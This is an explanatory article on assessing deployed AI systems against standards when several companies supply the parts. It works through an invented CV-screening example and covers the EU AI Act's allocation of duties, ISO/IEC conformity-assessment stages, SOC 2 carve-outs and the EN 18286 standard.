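# Assessing deployed AI systems against standards when several parties supply the parts

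## How standards, assessments and verification fit together

Conformity assessment shows whether something meets requirements set in advance. Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers have long done this for toys, boilers and medical devices, and they share a vocabulary for it. Lawmakers and standards bodies are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), which is difficult because most AI products combine parts from several parties. One company trains a large model, another writes software around it, a third may supply data, and the organisation that buys the result adds its own settings and staff. Each may have sound evidence about its own part, but that evidence may not show whether the assembled product does what it should.

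In an invented example, a software company sells a system that reads CVs and recommends candidates for interview. The company rents access to a large language model from the model's developer, buys a tool that turns uploaded files into plain text, and writes its own instructions for the model and a filter that deletes photographs and dates of birth. A hospital group uses the product for about 20,000 applications a year, and a recruiter reviews each recommendation. The software company has promised that when CVs differ only in signs of the candidate's sex, the system will recommend men and women at rates no more than 3 percentage points apart. The model's developer has published its own hiring test, in which the gap was half a percentage point.

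### Models and systems

The developer tested a foundation model, but the software company's promise concerns an AI system, so the half-point result does not show whether the company has kept its promise. A foundation model is a large trained model that others build on; EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. An AI system is the deployed whole: the model, its instructions, data sources, filters, tools and interface, and the human procedures around them.

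Official texts often don't clearly distinguish AI models from AI systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 for an AI model. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This fits Recital 97 of the EU's 2024 AI Act (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), which describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission likewise reasons that AI agents usually count as systems because they have some form of interface.

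The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page with the Act's definitions, also defines two roles that matter throughout, provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. The model's developer and the seller of the text-conversion tool are component suppliers (a descriptive term, not one of the Act's).

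An experiment on hiring shows how a true statement about a model can mislead a deployer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked commercial and open models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. In a simple set-up, with instructions that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost alike. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the warning still in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men.

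The models' parameters had not changed. The statement "This model shows minimal hiring bias" correctly reported the result of the simple test, but an employer who relied on it would have been wrong about its own system. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show smaller or different gaps. The reasoning would still largely apply, because the model's developer would not have tested the model with the employer's additions.

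Testing a model alone gives some information about the systems that contain it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, first alone and then with retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Phi-4-14B was the safest model both alone and with retrieval, and the same model came second each time. But Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third alone and last when the documents contained the harmful answer. A buyer would therefore have needed to test a model with retrieval to know whether its original ranking still held.

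### Three kinds of standard

A standard is a published document that states requirements or methods agreed by a recognised body or group. AI standards cover different subjects, and three kinds matter most to an assessor.

Management standards cover an organisation's roles, risk processes, records and routines for improvement. The best-known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A software company that follows it might have a named person who reviews complaints about bias and a procedure for approving new model versions. These measures are useful, but they are facts about the company. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI that controls physical equipment, notes that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system.

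Product standards concern the properties of the product itself. The AI Standards Hub gives the example of accuracy thresholds that a medical device must meet to count as safe for use in healthcare. The 3-point limit on the interview gap is a requirement of this kind, although in the example it comes from a contract.

Test-method standards specify how to measure a property, so that two laboratories testing the same system get comparable results. For the CV system, a method would have to specify how many pairs of CVs to use, for which jobs, how to signal a candidate's sex, and how to calculate the gap. The AI Standards Hub puts test methods and performance requirements under one heading. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates them, and the hiring experiment suggests why that is wise. With a limit of 3 points, a method that uses bare instructions could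 pass a model that a method with realistic instructions would fail, so a threshold means little without a specified test method.

Other catalogues group standards differently. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has four categories, including one for standards on audit and certification. *AI assurance an introductory guide*, a summary of UK government guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists five, including shared terminology and technical interfaces. The choice of categories matters less than checking whether a supplier's certificate concerns the supplier's organisation, a property of its product, or the way it ran a test.

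### From selection to surveillance

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and the demonstration can have a negative outcome. The "object" of the assessment can be almost anything to which requirements apply, including a product, a process, a service, a person, an organisation, or a combination of these. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the process of showing whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems, so the object is always the system and never the model alone.

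An assessment runs under a scheme, a set of rules that describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements and gives the methodology. ISO/IEC DIS 17067 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft guide to schemes, sets out the methodology's stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A description of the object, the requirements, any earlier results | Plan the work, choose methods, draw samples | A plan, and the items and records to examine |
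| Determination | The plan, the items and the records | Test, inspect, audit, verify, validate | Findings about those items and records |
| Review and attestation | The findings, and an account of how the assessor reached them | Check the work, decide, issue a statement | A decision and, if it is favourable, a statement of conformity |
| Surveillance | The statement, and information about changes and use | Repeat some or all of the earlier work | A statement that stands, or its suspension or withdrawal |

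Suppose an assessor takes the CV system through these stages. During selection, she records which versions of the model, instructions, text-conversion tool and filter she will examine. She plans to use 5,000 pairs of CVs across the kinds of post the hospital group advertises. She must also decide what to do with the developer's half-point result, because a scheme should state whether, and on what conditions, an assessor may use findings from before the assessment. Mistakes at this stage are hard to see later. If she draws CVs only from applicants for office jobs, the assessment will show nothing about how the system treats nurses, even if she carries out every later step correctly.

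During determination, the system recommends 1,400 of the 5,000 women's CVs and 1,150 of the men's, or 28% against 23%. The gap is 5 points, so the system fails the requirement. The software company rewrites its instructions, and the assessor draws 5,000 fresh pairs because the company could have tuned the new instructions to the old pairs. The system now recommends 1,250 of the women's CVs and 1,200 of the men's, or 25% against 24%. Sampling error could hide a somewhat larger gap, but the upper limit at the usual 95% level is about 2.7 points, which still meets the requirement.

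That result must go through review and a decision before it can support an attestation. In the draft guide, a test result pertains only to the items tested, while a statement of conformity can cover the entire object. Someone therefore has to justify extending the result from 10,000 CVs to all the applications the system will handle, and this should happen during review. The reviewer also checks whether the object fits the scheme's description and whether the assessor used the right requirements and followed the methodology. The next step is the decision, which ISO/IEC call the defining activity of conformity assessment. The attestation follows, which is the issue of a statement that the object has met the requirements. Some schemes stop at testing and issue no attestation, so a test report may give a buyer less assurance than the buyer assumes.

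The word "evaluation" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In the standard for bodies that certify products, it means selection and determination together, according to *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA). AI researchers use it to mean running a benchmark, which is at most a part of determination.

Surveillance means systematically repeating assessment work to keep a statement valid. A scheme can instead give the statement an expiry date and begin a new assessment afterwards. The draft guide links the need for surveillance to objects that can change significantly over time and to services that a supplier provides continuously. An AI system that calls a rented model over the internet fits both descriptions. If the developer replaces the model in March, a statement from January describes a system that no longer exists, even though the software company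 has changed nothing.

### Verification, validation and the three parties

Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The assessor is verifying when she compares the 1-point gap with the 3-point limit. Validation means confirming that the system suits its intended use. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a program that picked candidates at random would meet the 3-point requirement because it would treat men and women alike, apart from chance differences, but it would be useless for finding nurses.

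ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms a little differently. Verification confirms "truthfulness" and applies to events that have occurred or results already obtained, while validation confirms "plausibility" for a specific intended use. Both rest on evidence about specified requirements. Systems engineers generally use "validation" in the broader sense, which allows for the possibility that the requirements themselves were badly chosen. In machine learning, "validation data" are data that developers use to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings. Doing well on them does not mean that a system has passed validation in either of the other senses.

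A second set of terms describes who does the checking. In a first-party activity, the provider of the object does it, or the object itself does if it is an organisation. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first-party. In a second-party activity, the checker has a user's interest in the object, as the hospital group does when it audits its vendor. ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers in this category. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

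A first party's attestation is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certification, while a second party's has no special name. Accreditation is a third-party attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A laboratory's accreditation is therefore no evidence about any CV system. In EU law, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.

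### The conformity layer

None of these terms is specific to AI, and few deal with a system whose parts belong to different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's provider, the application's developer and the end user each control different components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, adds that testing components individually gives little insight into risks that arise from their interactions.

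"Conformity layer" is a convenient name for what has to exist above the model if a finding is to cover the whole system. It consists of the requirements, evidence, responsibilities and checks that apply to the assembled system and not to the model alone. It is a body of work and records, which several organisations may share, and it has seven jobs:

- Fix the object: record the versions, settings, data sources and human steps that the finding covers.
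- Allocate duties: name who answers for each part and who answers for the whole.
- Carry evidence between parties: hand over suppliers' results together with the conditions they depend on.
- Support a claim about the whole: show how evidence about the parts bears on each requirement for the system, and where it runs out.
- Test it: run the assembled system in conditions close to its real use.
- Attest: review the evidence and issue a statement with a definite scope.
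- Track change: decide which changes to a part reopen which findings.

The general guidance already allows for several of these. For example, a scheme can specify how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. Whoever writes the scheme has to supply the answer, and for AI some answers are missing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats combining component evidence into a defensible claim about a system as a central open problem.

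Component evidence is useful even when an assessor can test the finished system. Thousands of products may use the same model, and it costs less for its developer to look for a common fault once than for every provider to look separately. A supplier may also know of weaknesses that a test of the finished system would miss, since even 10,000 CVs are only a sample. Testing the whole system, in turn, can reveal interactions that no supplier could see.

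### Other meanings of "layer"

Writers on AI governance also use "layer" for levels of rules and institutions. The framework that Agarwal and Nene published in September 2025 is a clear example. It has five layers, which run from broad legal principles down to certificates, and each narrows the one above it. The authors tried it on two topics, AI fairness and the reporting of AI incidents. Their global entries for fairness, as of 2025, included these:

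| Layer | Main owners | Example for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations | EU AI Act |
| Standards | Standards organisations | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias |
| Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | IEEE P3198, then in development |
| Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry | Fairlearn, a software toolkit |
| Certification ecosystem | Developers, auditors | IEEE CertifAIEd |

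Two case studies by Agarwal and Nene show that the framework can be used to sort existing documents and find gaps. On fairness, they found few options for third-party certification, and on incident reporting, they found no globally accepted standard for what counts as an incident. The case studies do not test whether filling these gaps would make assessments more accurate.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) uses "layered" in yet another sense, to describe general AI standards supplemented by profiles for particular sectors. For example, a profile for clinical decision support would add its own metrics and thresholds.

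Both proposals concern the supply of rules and methods, whereas the conformity layer concerns one assembled system and the parties behind it. A country could fill all five of Agarwal and Nene's layers for fairness, and its assessors could still apply every procedure to a foundation model on its own rather than to the assembled system. A standard may also not cover the system being assessed. India's fairness standard came with requirements, procedures and a scoring method, but at the time of Agarwal and Nene's study it covered only tabular data and supervised learning. Work to extend it to large language models was under way. Until that work is done, the standard doesn't cover a system that uses such a model to read free-text CVs.

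## Defining the system to be assessed and who answers for each part

An assessor cannot tell whether a standard covers a system until someone has written down what the system is. A model number may be enough to identify a finished product from one manufacturer, but an AI system with several suppliers needs a longer description. It also needs a record of which company answers for each part, because each supplier can change its own part and few can see the whole system.

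### A larger CV-screening system

Suppose the invented software company now sells a larger version of its CV-screening system to a supermarket chain that receives 200,000 job applications a year. One firm sells access to the language model. A second sells an output filter that blocks any recommendation whose written reasons mention sex, age, family or health. A third runs a database of jobs and skills, which the system searches while it assesses a CV, so that a forklift licence counts towards a warehouse job. The software company adds its own instructions and a free open-source program that turns uploaded files into text.

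The software company is again the provider, and also the integrator because it assembles the parts. The supermarket chain is the employer and the deployer. The system scores each CV from 0 to 100 and recommends about 50,000 applicants a year for interview. The integrator has made the same 3-point promise as before.

### Describing the object

The description should be exact enough for an outsider to recognise the system and notice when it has changed. For the CV system, it might look like this:

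| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recommend applicants for interview for shop, warehouse and office jobs |
| Users | 40 recruiters who have completed the integrator's training |
| Operating conditions | CVs in English, up to six pages long, at most 3,000 a day |
| Versions | Model release of 3 March, filter 4.2, file converter 2.8, instructions revision 17 |
| Settings | Recommend at a score of 70 or more; send blocked outputs to a recruiter |
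| External services | Model and filter, reached over the internet; skills database, searched live and updated weekly |
| Human steps | A recruiter reads every recommended CV and one in ten of the others |
| Exclusions | Internal promotions, CVs in other languages, video interviews |

The intended purpose comes first because the other entries depend on it. Under the AI Act, it is the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. Suppose the integrator promises good candidates "for any role" in its brochure, while the technical documentation covers only shop, warehouse and office jobs. A pharmacist's application would then fall within the advertised purpose but outside the assessment. The assessor can catch this by comparing the brochure with the technical documentation.

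Settings matter as much as versions. If the filter blocks 4,000 outputs a year, the setting in the table sends all 4,000 CVs to a recruiter. Another setting could count those CVs as not recommended. Recruiters would then read only one in ten of them, leaving about 3,600 people a year whose CVs no recruiter had read, even though every component was the same.

The entry on human steps also needs numbers. "A recruiter reviews every recommendation" covers only the applicants whom the system recommends, though readers could take it to mean full human oversight. Even with the one-in-ten check and the blocked outputs, recruiters read fewer than 70,000 CVs a year, and more than 130,000 applicants receive a decision that no person has looked at.

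External services are harder to describe precisely. A supplier may sell access to a model under a name that later points to a newer release, so the integrator should record the dated release and log which release answered each request. The skills database has no stable version. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that some inputs to a system stay much the same for long periods while others, such as the data it retrieves, may change constantly. The integrator could keep a dated copy of the database for the assessment and state which kinds of updates the description allows, for example new job titles but no new scoring rules.

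An exclusion is only useful if the software enforces it. Suppose the logs show that the system scored 8,000 CVs in Polish last year, although the description excludes them. The finding then does not cover 4% of the system's work, and those applicants cannot know this. The integrator should make the system detect such CVs and pass them to a recruiter.

A supplier's certificate may cover something much narrower, even data or a single claim, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies. A certificate for the skills database could therefore be sound but cover only the accuracy of its entries.

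### The component inventory

Software companies often keep a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials also covers models and data sets, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. For the CV system, it would list the model, the filter, the skills database, the file converter and the smaller software packages they depend on. If someone discovers a fault in version 2.8 of the converter, the integrator can check within minutes whether its product is affected.

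The list's reliability depends on how it is compiled. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise auditors of companies that develop models not to rely on a single source. The auditor obtains an inventory of models from the company's registries and experiment records, then checks it against training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines.

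An assessor of the CV system could similarly compare the inventory with a record of every outside service the system contacted in a year. Suppose the record includes a second language model, which the integrator's engineers had added as a fallback for when the main model was overloaded, and which scored 3,000 applications. Nobody had tested whether it scored men and women differently, because nobody responsible for testing knew it was there.

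Even a complete inventory of parts leaves out much of the system being assessed. It usually omits the cut-off score, the order in which the parts run and the recruiters' one-in-ten check. It may also miss suppliers further up the chain, since the filter firm might rent a model from a fourth company. An entry such as "skills database, live" names a source but does not record its contents, which will be different next week. The inventory also shows who made each part but not who has to act when it fails.

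### The responsibility table

A responsibility table should list separately the party that does the work and the party that answers to the employer for the result, because these are often different companies.

| Duty | Who does it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice before withdrawing a model release | Model firm | Integrator |
| Block outputs that mention sex, age, family or health | Filter firm | Integrator |
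| Keep the job and skill entries correct | Database firm | Integrator |
| Watch for faults in the open-source converter | Integrator | Integrator |
| Keep the assembled system within the 3-point limit | Integrator | Integrator |
| Read recommended CVs and one in ten of the others | Employer | Employer |
| Compare recommendation rates for real applicants every quarter | Integrator's copy: employer. Employer's copy: integrator | Nobody |

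In the last row, the integrator assumed that the employer would compare the rates because the employer holds the applicants' records, while the employer assumed that the integrator would do it because the integrator had promised the 3-point limit. The table reveals this problem only because the two companies filled it in separately. In a joint meeting, they might have just written "both".

The AI Act does not fully settle who must compare groups. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must set up post-sale monitoring. The deployer must monitor the system's use, follow the provider's instructions and share relevant performance data. If the integrator's instructions never mention comparing groups, the employer can follow them exactly without making the comparison.

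Changes to the Act in 2026 made such checks easier for deployers but not compulsory. Lawmakers recognise that deployers can also cause harmful bias, in the recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), therefore lets deployers process specially protected personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Such data include ethnic origin and health, but not sex. The paragraph that allows this expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

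Suppose half the applicants are women and, after an update to the skills database, the share of women the system recommends falls from 25% to 21%, while the share of men stays at 25%. Over a year, the system would recommend 4,000 fewer women. That would be a good reason to repeat the test with paired CVs. It would not prove that the integrator had broken its promise, because real men and women may apply for different jobs and have different experience, while the promise concerns CVs that are otherwise identical. The parties could agree that the employer sends counts every quarter, and that the integrator compares them and repeats the test when the gap between the rates grows by more than a set amount.

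### How the AI Act allocates duties

The companies can divide the work among themselves, but the Act decides who answers to the authorities. Recruitment is one of its high-risk uses, and *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives a firm that builds a foundation model into an HR screening system as an example of an integrator with a provider's duties. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk obligations. Before the amendments were adopted, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, gave 2 December 2027 as the proposed start date for uses such as recruitment.

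Article 25 deals with chains of several companies. In the current version, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
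- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer can therefore become a provider without writing any code. If the supermarket chain had its recruiters rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the CV system, it would change the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that particular system. The original provider would still have to help the chain comply, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

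Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added "model" to the list. In the example, the integrator needs agreements with the model firm, the filter firm and the database firm.

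This rule exempts tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose AI models, offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. The file converter is exempt, so its volunteer authors owe the integrator nothing under it.

These agreements help the integrator meet its obligations but do not transfer them. If the filter firm stops answering questions, the integrator must still show that the whole system meets the requirements, by testing it more thoroughly or by replacing the filter. Teichmann's principles for allocating duties include control and foreseeability, meaning that a duty should fall on whoever can influence the outcome and foresee the harm. By these principles, the integrator should answer for the purpose, the settings and the combination of parts, but much less clearly for faults that arose in training a model it rents and cannot inspect.

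The case for making a single company responsible is mostly practical. Meyers and colleagues recall that, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, system providers argued that they could not be responsible for risks from the model. Model providers replied that they could not be responsible for risks that arose only in a particular system. Both arguments have some merit, but neither would help a rejected applicant. Meyers and colleagues accept that giving one company the main responsibility can be useful before a product goes on sale. They consider rigid roles counterproductive afterwards, when unforeseen problems appear and several companies may each have part of the explanation.

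### Where the allocation strains

Researchers have sorted AI value chains into types, which show how much the allocation of responsibility depends on the arrangement between the parties. The broadest set is in Engler and Renda (2022), *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which examines the Commission's original draft of the Act. Its seven types range from a company that builds a system for its own use to one that combines several developers' systems. The CV system belongs mainly to the last type, but it also includes a model that the integrator can use only through a restricted connection. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage such connections in high-risk systems because the provider would be selling something it could not fully observe.

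In another of the types Engler and Renda describe, a vendor sells software that trains a model on the buyer's data. If the integrator sold a program that learned from the supermarket chain's past hiring decisions, the integrator would control the code and the chain would control the data. Engler and Renda concluded that the two companies would have to assess the system together, and recommended that the Act discourage this type of arrangement too for high-risk uses. The final Act names a provider in each case, but that does not give the provider access to the other company's code or data.

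Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can change how a model behaves without changing who counts as its provider. Under Commission guidelines that Meyers and colleagues describe, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. An integrator that fine-tuned a large model on 50,000 old hiring decisions would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not count as the model's provider, even if the old decisions had taught the model to prefer men. The integrator would still answer under the Act for the CV system, including its bias, but the model firm's documentation would describe the original model, which behaved differently.

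Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an integrator that used one could keep the same version for years and test it as often as it liked. But it might have no supplier to talk to. Article 25 appears to require a written agreement with the developer, who may not know that the integrator exists, because the open-source exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Meyers and colleagues note that, under a separate rule, developers of free and open-source models without "systemic risk" (the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models) need not supply documentation to the companies that build on them. The integrator could therefore need an agreement about information that the developer doesn't otherwise have to prepare. Many models described as open also come with restrictions that may disqualify them from the exemptions.

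**Hosting platforms.** Many companies rent models through cloud platforms that offer many developers' models. The integrator then has a contract with the platform but may have none with the developer. Meyers and colleagues find it unclear whether such a platform counts as a distributor, a supplier or something else under the Act. They think its classification should depend on how far it selects and supervises the models it offers.

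An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can use other software. Suppose the integrator adds an agent that searches the web for information about applicants' former employers. The search company would influence who gets an interview without knowing that the CV system existed. Schnurr doubts that a provider could get a written agreement in such a case, and points out that a free web service is not usually open-source, so the exception would not apply. He thinks the provider may not even be able to identify every supplier when an agent combines several models and data sources to analyse job applications.

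Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, so the integrator would ask its direct suppliers and they would ask theirs. He would also limit the duties under Article 25 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is more workable than asking an integrator to sign agreements with dozens of companies it doesn't deal with directly, and it would stop rules for high-risk systems from spreading to ordinary web services. But Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely leaves open what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. The search company would also owe the integrator nothing. Apple and Microsoft, which supply such services themselves, were among the companies that gave support or input to the project behind his paper.

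The integrator would still answer for what the agent did with the search results. It could limit the agent to a list of permitted services and log every call. The description of the object would then include that list and a rule for what happens when a service is unavailable. The employer's part of the responsibility table would probably grow because, as Meyers and colleagues argue, the deployer of an agent has more say over its goals and permissions than the deployer of an ordinary system. Dividing the work among several agents is unlikely to take a system out of the high-risk category because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

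### Including or excluding subcontractors

Accountants who audit service companies have long dealt with a similar problem. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, the measures that keep its customers' data safe and its service reliable. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. When the company depends on a subcontractor's controls to meet these criteria, the report can treat the subcontractor in two ways.

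Under the inclusive method, the report describes the subcontractor's relevant controls and the auditor tests them together with the company's own. Under the carve-out method, the report states what the subcontractor does and lists the controls the company assumes the subcontractor operates, but the auditor does not test them. Suppose the integrator promises to keep CVs confidential, which depends partly on the model firm deleting them within 30 days. With the inclusive method, the auditor would examine deletion records at the model firm. With a carve-out, the report would list "deletes CVs within 30 days" as an assumed control, and the auditor would check only how the integrator supervises the model firm.

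A report that carves out a supplier can contain a favourable opinion even if that supplier is missing a control. To find out whether the model firm deletes the CVs, the employer has to obtain that firm's own report and check that it covers deletion. The two reports also have to cover the same period. If the integrator's report runs to December and the model firm's ends in September, the employer has no evidence of deletion for the last three months. The model firm's report may also carve out the company that runs its data centre.

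Under the inclusive method, a reader may take the auditor's opinion as approval of the model firm in general, even though the auditor tested only the controls that matter to the integrator's service. The method also requires the subcontractor's cooperation. A small filter firm that needs the integrator's business may open its records, while a model firm with thousands of customers may well refuse. If the report then includes the filter firm and carves out the model firm, how closely the auditor examines each one depends more on bargaining power than on risk.

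With either method, the report may list controls that the customer must operate, such as closing the accounts of recruiters who leave. These are easy to overlook, so the employer should copy them into the responsibility table. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that such reports cover a model provider's training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, because an audit of the provider's office network would provide little evidence about its model.

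A SOC 2 report can support the integrator's claims about confidentiality, but the SOC 2 criteria set no limit on the gap between men and women. The integrator also cannot use a carve-out to narrow its assessment under the AI Act. It must show that the system meets the requirements with the rented model included, even if the model firm holds much of the evidence.

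## Choosing standards and writing requirements that can be checked

Like the SOC 2 criteria, the main AI standards set no limit on the gap between men and women, so the two companies will have to set the numbers themselves. The integrator can still give the employer some useful evidence by following a standard for how it manages its work or by relying on a private test scheme.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

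An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found an organisation's management routines in place. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers.)

*CEDAR-42001* illustrates how far such a certificate is from a finding about a product. The researchers split the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions, wrote internal documents for an invented robot company, Meridian Robotics, and audited it. Meridian met the requirement on 143 questions, or 90%. They also scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales, and averaged the scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the parts of the system. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers averaged 2.5 or more, which they counted as high assurance.

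Meridian had an independent emergency stop and had tested its stopping distances. But it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service, and it had only partly checked a perception model it bought from a supplier. It had also left its communication network out of the scope of its management system, although the network carried the stop commands.

The percentages are not evidence about real companies, because the researchers wrote the documents and chose the cut-off. With other cut-offs and ways of averaging, the high-assurance share ranged from 22% to 46%. The split between types of question is more informative. In the Meridian audit, 127 of the 159 questions concerned governance of the company as a whole, and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or the people supervising them.

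The researchers then applied the same questions to a real accident from October 2023, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. They rated two of these as equally serious, one about the company's disclosure of information and the other about the car's behaviour after a collision, although better disclosure would not have stopped the car from moving.

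Cruise could not have held a certificate at the time, because ISO and the IEC published the standard two months after the accident. Accident reports also record failures in much more detail than routines that worked. The case therefore cannot show how often certified companies have such failures.

In the CV example, an auditor could confirm that the right person had approved revision 17 of the integrator's instructions without ever discovering that the revision had widened the gap between men and women from 1 point to 5.

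### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which includes procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and record-keeping. The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve this purpose and ruled it unsuitable, citing fundamental differences in the concept of risk and in the aims of the two management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the CV system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant who never finds out, she is harmed even though the integrator's objectives may not suffer at all.

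CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

The citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The integrator can point to a shared method whose adequacy the Commission has already reviewed, instead of having to defend its own method in detail.

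A "Z annex" at the back of the standard sets out the limits of the presumption by matching the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. In its request for the AI standards, the European Commission says the presumption applies to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A company that follows only half the clauses gets the presumption at most for the provisions matched to that half.

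CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17. This leaves out Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Authorities may therefore presume that the integrator has a proper procedure for testing its product, but not that the product passed the tests. The announcement's claim that "this standard changes everything" is overstated.

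### The missing EU standards and the new dates

EN 18286 is one of a set of standards that JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing at the Commission's request. It was the first to be published, and as of December 2026 it appears to be the only one with a citation.

| Subject | Article of the Act | A question it should help answer about the CV system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Does the integrator have procedures for tests and changes? | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
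| Risk management | 9 | Which harms to applicants did the integrator look for, and which remain? | In preparation |
| Data | 10 | Do the CVs used in development resemble those of real applicants? | In preparation |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | How often does the system score a qualified applicant below 70? | In preparation |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How should an assessor check the answers? | In preparation |

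The standards depend on one another. For example, a test procedure under EN 18286 needs a measure of accuracy, which belongs in another document. JTC 21 has written a technical report on how the standards fit together, and by February 2026 it was preparing to submit the report for public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

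*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending act that also gave deployers more room to check for bias, postpones the high-risk obligations that were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, the obligations were postponed because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

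Systems already on the market get a further concession. If the integrator lawfully sells its CV system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new obligations, until the design changes significantly. A product that depends on a rented model and weekly database updates may soon lose this concession.

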